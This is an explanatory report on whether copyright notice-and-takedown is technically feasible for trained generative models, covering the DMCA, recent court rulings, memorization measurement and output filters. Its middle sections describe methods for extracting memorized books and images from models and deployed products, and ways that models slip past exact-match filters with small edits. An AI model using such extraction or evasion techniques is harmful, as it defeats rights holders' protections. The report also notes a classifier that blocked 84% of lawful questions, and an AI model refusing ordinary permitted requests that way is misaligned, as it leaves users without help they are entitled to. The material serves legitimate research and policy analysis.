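# Whether notice-and-takedown is technically feasible for trained generative models

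## What a takedown notice asks for, and what a trained model contains

Notice and takedown is a procedure in copyright law in which a rights holder reports infringing material to an online service, and the service must promptly remove it or disable access to it. In the United States, the procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which created section 512 of the copyright statute. Video platforms and other websites that host users' uploads depend on section 512 because a site that meets its conditions does not owe damages for infringing files that users post. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbor.

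Companies that provide generative models have no safe harbor of their own. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright. A safe harbor modeled on the DMCA's could settle such disputes: a provider would take a work down when the owner complains and in return avoid liability for damages. But if the provider cannot find the work in its model, or cannot stop the model from producing it, the rights holder gives up a claim for damages and gets nothing in return. Whether providers can technically carry out a takedown therefore matters before anyone drafts such a law.

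### The procedure in section 512(c)

Section 512(c), as printed in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, protects a hosting service only against claims that arise from "storage at the direction of a user". To qualify, the service must have no knowledge of the infringement, or act quickly once it learns of it. It must also not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control, and it must name an agent to receive complaints.

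A rights holder sends a written notice to the service provider's designated agent. The notice must include a signature and contact details, identify the copyrighted work and the infringing material, and give "information reasonably sufficient to permit the service provider to locate the material". The sender must also declare a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and swear, under penalty of perjury, to having authority to act for the owner. If the notice omits the location, it does not count as evidence that the service knew of the infringement, and the service does not have to ask for the missing details. The service has to ask only when the notice substantially identifies the work, the material and a way to reach the sender.

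After a valid notice, the service must "remove, or disable access to" the material. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists the remaining steps, which protect the uploader. The service tells the uploader about the removal, and the uploader may reply with a counter-notice if the removal was a mistake. The service then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the original complainant has gone to court. A counter-notice, too, must identify where the material appeared before the service took it down.

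Most of the notice-and-takedown procedure assumes there is a file at an address. The notice identifies the file, the service deletes or hides it, and the counter-notice identifies where it used to be. Section 512(d), the parallel rule for search engines, covers services that only link to infringing material, but the notice must still identify the link.

Notice-and-takedown fits a trained model badly at nearly every step. No user asked the provider to store the work, since the provider chose the training data and ran the training. There is therefore no uploader to inform and nobody with an obvious reason to send a counter-notice, although a mistaken takedown could still hurt a critic who quotes the work or an author whose text resembles it. The most practical problem is that a work in a model has no address. Mass Law Blog's *A Postscript to my AI Series* (2024) argues that owners cannot issue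 notices at all, because a notice typically gives a web address and nobody can point to the place in a model where a work sits. The post also reports finding no major AI case in which a plaintiff had relied on section 512(c).

That is probably right about the present statute, but it is too pessimistic about what a redesigned notice could contain. A rights holder could name the work and attach a prompt that makes the model produce it. The provider could run the prompt, compare the output with the original, and run it again after the takedown. A prompt still identifies the material less well than a web address does. Deleting a file removes that copy, whereas many other prompts may produce the same text, and the model generates its answer anew each time.

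### From training data to weights

A work has no address in a trained model because of how training works. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine what it generates. For a language model, the developer's software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. In symbols, training lowers the loss L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the training text. Each adjustment changes a great many weights, and later passages change the same weights again, so a novel has no region of its own in the finished model.

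The details of training are different for image models, but the result is the same kind of object. The High Court's judgment in Getty Images v. Stability AI, an English lawsuit over the image generator Stable Diffusion, includes a technical description that both sides agreed on. Software compresses each training image and adds random noise to it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the noise. One image has only a limited effect because it competes with the other images in its batch. When many training examples have the same effect on some of the weights, those weights move consistently in one direction.

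Professor Brox, an expert witness in that case, compared the size of the dataset, about 220 terabytes, with that of the weights, 3.44 gigabytes. The ratio is roughly 64,000 to one, so the weights cannot hold all the training images. They could still hold some, and the experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on.

*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the definition of memorization that much of the legal debate now uses. A model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. The paper distinguishes memorization from extraction, in which a user deliberately gets the model to output memorized data, and from regurgitation, in which the model outputs such data whatever the user intended. Memorization happens during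 training, whether or not the model ever outputs the data later.

Their main example comes from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Given the opening of a Times article about taxi medallions, OpenAI's GPT-4 reproduced the next several paragraphs with only scattered changes, such as "its yellow cabs" instead of "its signature yellow cabs".

Memorization also comes in degrees, because most models pick each token partly at random. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 at each of 50 steps, it will produce the whole passage about 60% of the time. If another model gives it a probability of 0.5 at each step, the chance falls below one in a quadrillion. A rights holder could obtain a copy only from the first model, although both have learned something from the text.

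### Three operations that could count as a takedown

For a model, "taking down" a work might mean deleting it from the training data, removing it from the weights, or blocking it in outputs. Deleting it from the training data is the simplest option if the company kept the dataset and can find every copy, including quotations and reposts, but this only affects models trained afterward.

Removal means taking the work's encoding out of the weights. The certain way is to retrain the model without the work. Researchers have also developed methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust the existing weights and need less computation. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that changing the model may be "trivially easy or impractically hard", depending on its architecture, data and training algorithm.

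Blocking, or suppression, stops the work from reaching the user without changing the model's weights. A provider can have the system refuse certain prompts, or use an output filter that checks each answer against a database of protected works.

Section 512(c) lets hosts respond to a notice by either removing material or disabling access to it. A video site that makes a clip unavailable but keeps the file on a server has disabled access. By the same reasoning, a model provider whose filter reliably blocked a song lyric would also have disabled access, even if the weights still encoded the lyric. If a new safe harbor kept the statute's wording, suppression alone might satisfy it.

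The argument for filtering holds only while the provider controls all access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the filter. The argument is also weaker if the law treats the weights themselves as an infringing copy, because a filter doesn't remove that copy.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

OpenAI replied to the New York Times that the newspaper had manipulated the model with unusual prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen made the same point by joking that a toothpick maker must be an infringer too, because if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert its length into binary code and then into English, you can find today's newspaper in it. Both are making a serious claim that the copying happens in the prompt and that the model is a neutral tool.

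Cooper and Grimmelmann reject this. They argue that a model is far better at generating some outputs than others because of its training. The toothpick comparison fails because, to read an article off a toothpick, you must already know which measurement to take, down to thousands of digits, and those digits amount to the article. Some of the prompts in the Times case were a single sentence long, so most of the text that followed had to come from the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it under US copyright law. They do not say that the copy is unlawful, which would depend on defenses such as fair use.

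The Munich Regional Court reached a similar result on November 11, 2025, when it ruled for GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, in its suit against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court was convinced the models behind ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that such memorization is a reproduction under copyright law. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in outputs or in the model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Read literally, the order requires more than a filter, which can block outputs but does not remove the lyrics from the model.

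According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the judges acknowledged that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm expects companies to respond with a mix of filters, internal guidelines, licenses and retraining of later versions.

OpenAI appealed the ruling in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and HLC lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. GEMA has largely won a second case in Munich, against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a late-July report on the music site laut.de, describes that judgment as open to appeal.

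The English High Court reached the opposite conclusion on November 4, 2025, in a suit by Getty Images, a photo agency, against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The court held that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, which took place outside the United Kingdom, leaving an argument about imports. English law also treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, and Getty said the model's weights were such an article.

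The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. Getty argued that the way Stable Diffusion's weights were created was enough for infringement, and did not claim that the model contained reproductions of its photographs. The Munich court considered nine specific lyrics and found that the models could reproduce them. The English judgment therefore offers little guidance on a model that has demonstrably memorized the work in dispute.

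The High Court's earlier ruling may not stand. On December 16, 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the same judge allowed Getty to appeal on all its copyright grounds, calling the issue a novel point on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* says a central question is whether an article must store a copy to be an infringing copy. The case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

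American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of works it has memorized. They have generally rejected the broader theory that a model is an infringing derivative of everything in its training data. Lemley and Cooper expect judges to take a functional approach and find a copy of a particular work only where extracting it is straightforward. They call that outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the cases they discuss, though he had no such clients by July 2026. Cooper has also written, with Grimmelmann, that memorized works are in the model. The two positions are compatible, because a work can be in the weights as a technical matter and still be too hard to extract for a court to treat the model as a copy of it.

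A functional test would make extraction measurements legally decisive for each work. Courts would also have to decide whether to test the bare model or the product with its filters on, since a lyric might come out of the model easily but hardly ever out of the product. If they tested the product, suppression could weaken the claim that a copy exists at all, but if they tested the bare weights, only removal would help.

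### Proposals for a safe harbor

*From safe harbours to AI harbours* (Lin and Guan, 2025, Journal of Intellectual Property Law & Practice) is one proposal for adapting the DMCA's bargain. Lin and Guan think the existing procedure suits generative AI poorly. Responsibility for an output is spread over data suppliers, model developers and the companies that deploy the models. Providers help create the output, whereas a host only stores content. And because the output goes straight to one user, rights holders may never see the infringement they would have to report. Lin and Guan would keep conditional immunity but give each of the three groups its own duties, with more protection for those that do more.

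Congress has so far concentrated on training. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes the TRAIN Act, a bill that would let copyright holders see training records to find out whether a developer used their work. That could help a rights holder decide whether to send a notice, though a work's presence in the training data does not show that the model memorized it. Other proposals would create civil liability for training on copyrighted material. The White House framework of March 2026 leaves the fair use question to the courts and suggests that Congress consider voluntary or collective licensing. Giella mentions no takedown duty for trained models in any of these measures.

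## Checking whether a model can reproduce the work

When a provider receives a notice, it first has to find out whether its model can reproduce the work, and how readily. If it can't, there is nothing to take down. The result may also matter in court, under the functional test that Lemley and Cooper expect judges to apply.

In a standard test for language models, researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from the work, give the model the first 50 as a prompt and check whether it produces the next 50. Fifty tokens are about 37 English words. In the simplest version of the test, the model takes the most probable token at every step, and only an exact match counts.

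A short match is weak evidence of memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from articles that postdate it. With a 10-token match, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate, estimated from the newer passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was just predictable English. At 50 tokens, the two figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The prompt also must not contain the answer, because a capable chatbot will repeat any sentence on request, whether it was in the training data or not.

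### Early extraction experiments

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that people who can only query a model can still recover parts of its training data. They generated three sets of 200,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-2 and ranked them by several signs of memorization. One ranking favored text that GPT-2 predicted easily but an ordinary compression program could not shrink much, a sign that the model had probably memorized it. The team picked 1,800 candidates, searched for them online and had GPT-2's developers check them against the training data. They found 604 memorized samples, some of which each appeared in only one training document.

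A provider therefore cannot dismiss a notice just because the work appeared in only one place in the training data. But the experiment is a poor template for handling notices, because the team collected whatever the model produced and did not look for particular works. A novel's absence from 600,000 random samples is very weak evidence that the model cannot reproduce it.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues prompted models with text from their training data. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, on roughly 500,000 sequences. Each prompt contained all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence, and the model had to produce those 50 exactly.

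A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of sequences reproduced by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. The largest model reproduced 33% of sequences from 50-token prompts and 65% from 450-token prompts. These percentages are far above those for ordinary text because the team chose many duplicated sequences for the test. To check that larger models were not just better at predicting text, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

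Of these effects, duplication makes takedown most difficult, because models are most likely to reproduce works that many websites quote, repost or pirate, and a provider would also find it hardest to remove every copy of those works from its training data. Prompt length affects the test, since a provider that tried only short prompts could wrongly report that its model does not reproduce a work. Rights holders can help because they have the full text and can supply prompts of any length.

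Image models need a different test, because one picture can be a copy of another even if every pixel differs slightly. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total. They flagged a probable copy if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, because a model usually produces varied pictures when it isn't reproducing a memorized one. They compared pictures tile by tile, because comparing whole images matched pictures that shared only a gray background. They recovered more than a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, which is few for such a large search.

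Removing duplicates before training does not eliminate the problem. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, obtained largely intact training images even from newer systems whose developers had done this. Testing a model after a notice about a photograph can also be difficult, because extraction tests for image models usually depend on side information such as captions (*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, 2026). The photographer may not know which caption accompanied the picture in training, but the provider can look up the caption if it kept the dataset.

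### How often a passage comes out

A yes-or-no test that always takes the model's most probable token misses some copies, because deployed models usually pick tokens partly at random. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when tested this way, reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage but got the next one wrong because the correct token was only the second most probable. With random sampling, the same model produced all 50 tokens 16.2% of the time.

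Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability p that a single attempt produces the passage. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the passage at least once is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.001, setting the formula equal to 0.9 gives n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.999), so a user needs about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the passage. Even this low probability requires a model that predicts the text very well. Since p is the product of 50 token probabilities, it reaches 0.001 only if their geometric mean is about 87%. Few people would try 2,300 times, but if a million users of a popular product each entered the opening of that passage once, about a thousand would get the rest.

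Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate p, the probability that the model produces the passage in one attempt, without running thousands of attempts. Software feeds the whole passage through the model once, reads the probability of each correct token and multiplies these probabilities.

### Which books models reproduce

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. Half of the 200 were a random sample, and the rest included popular titles and books by authors who had sued Meta. For each book, the software tested 100-token windows starting ten characters apart. The researchers then calculated coverage, the share of the book inside passages with p of at least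 0.001.

Most of the models had memorized little of most books, with extreme exceptions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was about 96% for the first Harry Potter novel and close to complete for George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers generated a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book from only its first few words. The same model had memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for three models whose developers trained them on Books3, which contains both novels.

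| Model | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A provider therefore has to test each work on each model. An average across many works doesn't show whether a model can reproduce a particular one. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of passages sampled from across Books3, even though it had memorized some of the books whole. The result can also depend on the choice of prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

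Quotations can produce misleading matches. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet Phi 4 could complete lines from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech that one of the test books quotes. A provider that counted those matches would wrongly conclude that its model had memorized the book.

The testing takes a manageable amount of computing time. The project ran more than 3,000 experiments using 394 days of processor time, an average of about three hours each on a single graphics processor.

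It is harder to decide what to do about passages that a model has memorized but almost never produces. In their 2026 work on first principles, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen in training. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel scored higher than anything in the later book, which is evidence of memorization. But only 12.3% of the novel was almost certain to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if small changes are allowed. At a thousand attempts per second, the least probable memorized passages could take several times the age of the universe to appear. A provider that only has to keep the novel out of outputs can concentrate on the passages that could realistically appear, while removing the novel from the weights would involve more than two-thirds of the text.

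### Copies that exact matching misses

Most extraction tests count only identical copies, although a copy does not have to be identical to infringe copyright. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also counted outputs that differ from the original by up to five token edits in a 50-token passage. There are too many such variants to add up all their probabilities, so their software follows the 20 most probable continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of those that end close to the original. The total is a minimum estimate and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

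The simple exact-match test found that 0.61% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data were extractable. Allowing for random sampling raised this to 1.42%, and also counting near matches raised it to 2.57%. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages were extractable only when near matches counted, and for 1,289 of these the chance of an exact copy was zero. In some cases the only difference was a space next to a dash. If a provider tested its takedown by exact matching alone, a model that reproduced a passage with one such change would pass.

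### Testing deployed products

Rights holders usually have to work with a finished product, without access to its weights or token probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such products between mid-August and mid-September 2025. In response to plain requests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3%. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so coincidence cannot explain these figures.

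Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. Even that probably overstates the risk for a typical book, because the team mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily and reported the most successful run for each. They notified the companies in September 2025 and found in December that their procedure still worked on some of the products.

In March 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that modified versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce as much as 85 to 90% of some books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words and that the experiments lacked a comparison with text the models had never seen. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.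 Cooper is not neutral, having co-written several of the other measurements, including the one with Ahmed, but the OLMo results on 10-token matches support the objection. Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about today's products.

### Deciding when a takedown is done

The same measurements can show whether a takedown worked. The provider and the rights holder first agree on the passages, the prompts, the number of attempts and how close an output must be to count as a match, so that neither side can pick convenient passages afterward. They then run the same test before and after the takedown. The results for *Beloved* and *The Great Gatsby* support including long prompts and counting near matches. An independent tester should also keep some passages secret, because a provider could otherwise block only the agreed ones.

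If the second run produces no matches in N independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that the true match rate is below about 3/N. That bound is 1% after 300 attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. It comes from the chance of seeing no matches when the true rate is p, which is (1 − p)ᴺ and falls to 5% when p is about 3/N.

This limit applies only to the prompts in the test, and a longer or differently worded prompt may still make the model reproduce the passage. The attempts must also be independent. If a product always picks the most probable token, 3,000 repetitions of one prompt count as one attempt. If the tester tries 3,000 different passages once each, the result limits only the average rate across them, so the test could easily miss a passage that the model reproduces half the time.

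A provider can avoid most of this sampling by calculating p from the weights. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping windows, and the provider can check for exact copies by running each through the model once. An outsider who sampled every window 3,000 times would need 81 million attempts. However, the calculation covers only the model itself, so a provider that relies on an output filter still has to test the finished product.

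Without the weights, a rights holder cannot calculate these probabilities and has little control over how the product picks tokens. The provider may also change the product between the two runs for unrelated reasons. Most importantly, a refusal looks the same from outside whether the provider has removed the work from the weights or only blocked it in outputs. A rights holder can therefore check whether the product suppresses the work on chosen prompts, but looking for evidence of removal requires access to the weights or an auditor who has it. Even then, a low score does not prove the work is gone, because the model may still hold the text in a form those prompts do not bring out.

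## Blocking the work in the model's output

If a test shows that a model can reproduce a work, the provider's fastest response is to block the work in outputs. The provider can add the work to an output filter by indexing its text, but it needs a copy of the text to do so. A notice under section 512(c) only has to identify the work, so a notice procedure for models would probably also have to require the rights holder to supply a full copy.

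### Four blocking methods

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before every conversation. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, quote one from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which instructed the model not to reply with "content that violates copyrights for books, news articles, or song lyrics". An instruction like this is easy to add, but it doesn't identify any particular work, and nothing checks whether the model follows it.

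MemFree, a method by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues, stores every sequence of n consecutive tokens from the listed works in a blocklist. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a stored sequence. If it would, MemFree rejects the token and tries the next most probable one, until a token passes.

This rule still allows near-verbatim copying. If n is 10, the model can copy nine tokens, change the tenth and repeat, because every ten-token sequence then includes a changed token. An output could match 90% of a listed passage without breaking the rule.

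GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant that suggests computer code, has had a filter since June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the filter originally blocked suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. GitHub now compares each suggestion and the surrounding code (about 150 characters) with an index of all public repositories on its site. Depending on the user's settings, Copilot either discards a match or shows it with a link to the source. Typically, less than 1% of suggestions match. GitHub says some Copilot products can only show references, and Microsoft notes that the filter does not cover Copilot's coding agent.

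Copilot shows that a company can run output matching in a large product, but its index would work poorly for takedowns. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, so a newly reported work might not be blocked until the next refresh. The index may also omit code that GitHub deleted before the last refresh, so a programmer who gets a pirated copy taken off the site could also remove the text the filter needs to recognize the code. A takedown filter would need its own lasting record of each reported work.

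Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, developed BloomScrub, which checks complete answers. It relies on a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can report whether a piece of text is on a list. A Bloom filter sometimes reports a match by mistake but never misses a listed piece. The process has four steps:

1. The software cuts the listed works into overlapping pieces of 25 characters and records them in the Bloom filter.
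2. It cuts the model's answer in the same way, looks up each piece and joins consecutive hits into one quotation.
3. If a quotation is too long, a second language model receives the answer and the offending quotations, with an instruction to rewrite them. The software then checks the new version.
4. If a long quotation remains after a fixed number of rewrites, the system declines to answer.

Each additional hit extends a quotation by one character, so k consecutive hits mean a quotation of 25 + k − 1 characters. With 76 hits, the quotation is 100 characters long. A limit of 50 characters corresponds to 26 hits.

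Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained further on 28,000 New York Times articles. Without it, around 20% of answers contained a quotation longer than 100 characters. BloomScrub reduced that to 0.0%, although 10.9% of answers still contained a quotation longer than 50 characters. When the system could decline to answer, that share also fell to zero, which implies that it refused roughly one request in nine. Every request in the test was the opening of a listed article, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The model's score on questions about facts in the articles barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

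### Comparing the methods

Wei and colleagues built a benchmark, CoTaEval, to test whether takedowns could work for language models. They evaluate each method on three criteria: the model's outputs should not resemble the text listed for takedown, the model should keep its general ability and its knowledge of facts in that text, and the method should not slow the model much. The second criterion includes facts because copyright law does not protect them.

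The benchmark has two settings. In the memorization setting, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on news articles until it could reproduce them, then prompted it with the articles' openings. In the retrieval setting, they left the models unchanged and put the listed text in the prompt, as if a search tool had fetched it.

They also tested R-CAD, which looks up the listed passage closest to the user's prompt and runs the model twice, once normally and once with that passage in view. The software then lowers the scores of tokens that the passage makes more likely. For a weight α, the adjusted score is:

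(1 + α) × normal score − α × score with the passage in view

The table gives results for the memorization setting, including four unlearning variants, which adjust the weights using different training objectives. The fact score measures word overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers to questions about the listed articles.

| Method | Win rate | Fact score | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
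| No intervention | 19.6% | 40.5 | 1.00× |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 1.00× |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 0.94× |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 0.53× |
| Unlearning: gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 1.00× |
| Unlearning: gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 1.00× |
| Unlearning: KL minimization | 61.4% | 16.9 | 1.00× |
| Unlearning: preference optimization | 66.2% | 28.3 | 1.00× |

A method's win rate is the probability that it beats another randomly chosen method on a random article and one of eight measures of similarity. It does not measure the share of copying that the method blocks. The unmodified model, for example, blocks nothing but has a win rate of 19.6%. Adding or dropping a method can change every win rate, so win rates from different experiments are not comparable.

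No method did well on all three criteria. Preference optimization had the highest win rate but lowered the model's fact score by 30%, and gradient difference lowered it by 58%. Gradient difference also cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 35.3 to 15.8. The unlearning speeds exclude the time needed to adjust the weights beforehand. R-CAD's fact score is misleadingly high because the questions normally did not trigger the method. When the software did retrieve the relevant article, the score fell to 5.7.

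These figures are weak evidence of how large the effects would be in a current product. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the 7B version is very small by today's standards. The researchers also created the memorization by fine-tuning, and it may behave differently from memorization in ordinary training. Even the ranking of the methods changed with model size. In the retrieval setting with news articles, the system prompt had a higher win rate than MemFree on the 7B model (59.1% to 45.7%) but a lower one on the 70B model (28.4% to 62.8%).

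Weaknesses that follow from how a method works are more likely to carry over to models of other sizes. A ban on exact sequences will allow near copies whatever the size of the model. System prompts should work better as models get better at following instructions, but some outputs can still copy heavily even when the average result is good. When Zhang and colleagues tried a system prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate rose slightly, but the longest overlap with an original article stayed at 542 characters.

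### What filters miss and what they wrongly block

Small changes defeat exact matching. Wei and colleagues found that models running under MemFree tended to add spaces, line breaks or misspellings and then continue with the listed text. Filters can partly fix this by ignoring differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters, as BloomScrub does, and by searching for near matches.

Paraphrase is much harder to catch because a close retelling may share no long string with the original. A translation shares even less text but can still infringe copyright if it is unauthorized. A filter could compare meanings, but it would then have to distinguish a retelling that copies too much from a lawful summary.

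In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on five public-domain novels, as stand-ins for protected books, and added a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and triggers a refusal if it predicts copying. Their similarity test flagged only one of 200 answers to questions about events in the novels as too close to the text, but the classifier achieved this by blocking 84% of the questions. One question of this type asks for a description of Jonathan Harker's first encounter with Dracula, which any study guide could lawfully provide.

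Wei and colleagues cite research in which image and video generators reproduced copyrighted characters. A famous character in a new pose may not match any stored picture, so the provider needs software that recognizes the character itself. Such software could also block parodies and news illustrations.

Text filters also block lawful material. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" has 62 characters and would exceed a 50-character limit wherever it appeared. BloomScrub's rewriting step can leave such names unchanged, but if the system must enforce the limit strictly, it has to refuse the whole answer. Text matching also can't distinguish a user who wants a paragraph for a book review from one who wants it for a pirated edition. A book on the blocklist may quote the Bible or an old speech, and the filter will block those lines too unless the provider removes them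 from the list.

One might expect this collateral loss to grow as notices accumulate. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, set out to show that it does and found otherwise. The experiment used a blocklist of ten-token sequences, as in MemFree, and measured how many tokens of ordinary text it would block:

| Passages on the blocklist | Ordinary tokens blocked |
|---|---|
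| 758 | 0.000% |
| 4,935 | 0.140% |
| 9,870 | 0.140% |

The loss rose at first, then stayed the same when the list doubled. That is encouraging, but the largest list held 2.24 million sequences, about as much text as 17 novels of 100,000 words. A major provider could receive notices for thousands of books, and results from three small lists can't show what effect a list that long would have.

The same filter cut the share of words in listed passages that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches from 41.9% to 2.0%, and it never intervened on 850 ordinary prompts. This is much better than MemFree's result in CoTaEval. One possible reason is that Wei and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable permitted token, which may lead it back into the passage after a forced change, whereas Vijayavallabh's version sampled tokens at random.

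A blocklist doesn't protect a work that nobody has reported. This is acceptable for notice and takedown, since the DMCA also relies on owners to find and report infringing copies.

### Mathematical guarantees

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) does not need a list. It pairs a capable model that may have memorized protected works with a weaker "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the software blends the two models' predictions, staying as close to the capable model's as it can without moving too far from the safe model's.

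The method measures that distance in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm. An event with probability p has a surprise of −ln p nats, so each additional nat makes an event about 2.7 times less likely. If q(y) is the blended system's probability of producing a text y and s(y) is the safe model's, the distance is:

D = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / s(y)]

The provider sets an allowance in nats for each token, and the software carries any unused amount forward to later tokens. It also reduces the starting budget when the prompt itself looks like memorized text. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the capable model and the safe one. Running it with a small safe model alongside Llama 3.1 70B took about 1.1 times as long as running the large model alone.

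Vijayavallabh accepts the mathematics but argues that the budget is too large to protect anything. A typical 50-token passage from a protected book has a probability s of less than one in 10⁶⁹ under a safe model that was not trained on it, which corresponds to a median surprisal of 159.8 nats. A system that always outputs this passage has q = 1, so its distance from the safe model is ln(1/s), or 159.8 nats. Any budget of that size or more therefore permits a system that copies the passage every time.

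He et al. set the limit at 3 nats per token, which gives a 200-token answer a budget of 600 nats, nearly four times the amount at which the passage loses all protection. At 0.5 nats per token, the budget is 100 nats, and the guarantee is only that the passage will appear in at most 63% of answers. With a budget this small, the blended system's answers were no better than the safe model's own in Vijayavallabh's main comparison.

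The objection convincingly criticizes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that the method fails to block copying. Vijayavallabh found that, at 3 nats per token, a single request recovered only about 1.2% of the protected text from a model that had memorized it. A provider could reasonably use Anchored Decoding as a filter with good test results, but it could not honestly tell a rights holder that the mathematics rules out a copy.

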